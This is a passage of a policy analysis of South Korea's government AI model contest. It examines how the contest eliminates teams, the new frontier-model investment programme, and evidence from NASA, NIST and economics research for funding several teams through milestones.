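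Changing the tests makes it harder for a team to spend a year tuning its model to one benchmark. But the ministry loses much of this advantage when it negotiates the changes with the remaining teams, who learn what is coming and can argue for tests their models do well on. Teams that have already been eliminated have no say. An official at one surviving team said that the government had never described the split of 40, 35 and 25 points as fixed, and that several other splits were possible.

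In its original call for entries to the AES contest, NIST named security, cost and each design's practical characteristics as its criteria. It kept those criteria for the next three years, even as the attacks changed. A ministry could similarly fix the abilities it wants and their weights at the start, then replace the questions in every round. South Korea would have found this difficult in 2025, when agents mattered less than they do now. It could still fix the weights for safety and reliability, which will probably remain important.

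Six-month rounds also favour quick work. Suppose a team can choose between tuning that adds 2 points by the next evaluation and a new training method that adds nothing for six months but 5 points after a year. A team that fears elimination will choose the tuning. Careful safety research, like the new training method, may often produce no gain by the next evaluation and a larger one later.

### The third round and the frontier programme

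The teams have until the end of January 2027 to finish their models. The ministry expects to finish evaluating them in mid-February, about two months later than it first planned, and will support the two finalists until the end of 2027. According to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026), the 95% target is measured against leading models released in the previous six months.

In October 2026 the government announced a separate programme to build a frontier model, meaning one close to the best in the world, so it will no longer rely mainly on the finalists. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data. Companies would have to match the money with private funds. The finalists can either join this programme or adapt their existing models for particular industries (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5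 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

The government wants to take a stake in the developer instead of giving grants, and the state-run Korea Development Bank would review the investment. The requirement for private money may help screen out weaker models, because a company with a promising model should find investors more easily. However, a famous company with an ordinary model should also find investors more easily.

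Ryu now calls the 95% target vague and hopes for a model comparable to the best open Chinese ones. The ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the National Assembly approved the budget in December and to choose recipients as early as February. Development should begin in March 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

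*Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026) describes a new competition that is open to other companies, so reaching the last two does not guarantee a place. However, the ministry intends to use the third-round results when it chooses, and is considering some advantage for the finalists. The official prize, a finalist's chips for 2027, would be worth about 80 billion won at the August rental price. The frontier investment of 4.7 trillion won is nearly 60 times as large, so even a slightly better chance of winning it could matter more to a team than the chips. In Rosen's model, a bigger reward at the end raises effort in the last round, but it also strengthens the temptation to game that round's tests.

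One of the contest's expert judges said contestants were bound to be confused when a new competition opened two months before the old one finished. A team may have to apply to the new competition while it is still training the model on which the ministry will assess it.

Some experts doubt that both programmes should continue. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public offices to prefer a frontier model once one exists, and suggests concentrating resources on it. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define the new goal first and avoid paying for the same data twice. According to Ryu, the companies and experts that the ministry consulted agreed that spreading chips among competitors would not close the gap with the leaders (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*). Those companies hope to receive the concentrated resources,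 but their technical point is reasonable, because none of ten teams with 1,000 chips each can train a model that needs 10,000.

### The case for keeping several teams

The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has moved away from elimination. He wrote on Facebook in September that the ministry had designed the contest when chips were scarce, and that with more available, the question had become how to develop more promising teams rather than which ones to drop. Ryu has admitted that the contest stigmatized the companies it eliminated, though he considers this unavoidable given the chip shortage. An industry official told Nam that people had worried from the start that customers would take elimination as proof of weak technology.

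An organiser can instead keep several teams and pay each one when it reaches an agreed milestone. NASA did this to get spacecraft that could take astronauts to the International Space Station. Its evaluators rated Boeing's proposal above SpaceX's, but in 2014 NASA gave contracts to both, worth up to $4.2 billion for Boeing and up to $2.6 billion for SpaceX. SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing did so only in 2024, and NASA brought its capsule back without the crew after thruster trouble. If NASA had kept only the top-rated bidder, it would have had to keep buying seats from Russia for years longer.

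Diversity helps most when nobody knows which approach will work. Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani (2011) studied 9,661 software contests for *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*. Adding competitors made contestants try less hard on average, as Taylor predicted, but it also raised the chance of an exceptional solution. For the most uncertain problems, the second effect was stronger. Making a language model reliably safe is surely one of those problems, which weakens the argument for a field of two.

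Longer support also encourages people to try slower methods. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and reviews its researchers after five years, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The Howard Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. The institute chooses people it expects to do exceptional work, so selection may explain some of the difference.

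Goodhart's law also applies to milestones, because they are targets too. A team just below a milestone has the same reason to tune its model as a team just above a cut, and a team that has passed one can relax until the next payment. But a rival's inflated score doesn't hurt a team that is paid for reaching a fixed standard, whereas in a ranking an honest team has to game the test too or risk elimination. Teams paid by milestone also have less to lose by sharing safety methods.

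The drawback of keeping more teams is the cost. South Korea could afford a third team in 2027, which would need about 80 billion won of chips, or 1.7% of the planned frontier investment. But giving five teams 10,000 chips each, the frontier scale, would cost 19.5 trillion won for the chips alone. Keeping several teams therefore makes more sense for models of ordinary size, or for research on safety and reliability, than for one very large training run.

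Experts have also asked the ministry to preserve the work of the teams it cuts. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University told 서 that the losers' abilities are a national resource, and that companies ranked third to tenth could still compete abroad in their specialities. The columnist 안, who had defended the August result, said that what happened to the eliminated team over the next six months would show whether the government really wanted to build an industry. Ryu had already ruled out special help for Motif, which can apply to other programmes like anyone else.

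A cheaper compromise would follow NIST's use of alternates. The ministry could let the lowest-ranked team enter the next evaluation but cut the team's chips to a quarter, at a cost of about 10 billion won per half-year. The team could then keep working on an existing model, though it couldn't train a much larger one, and the ministry would have a second developer ready if a red-team round found a serious flaw in a finalist's model.
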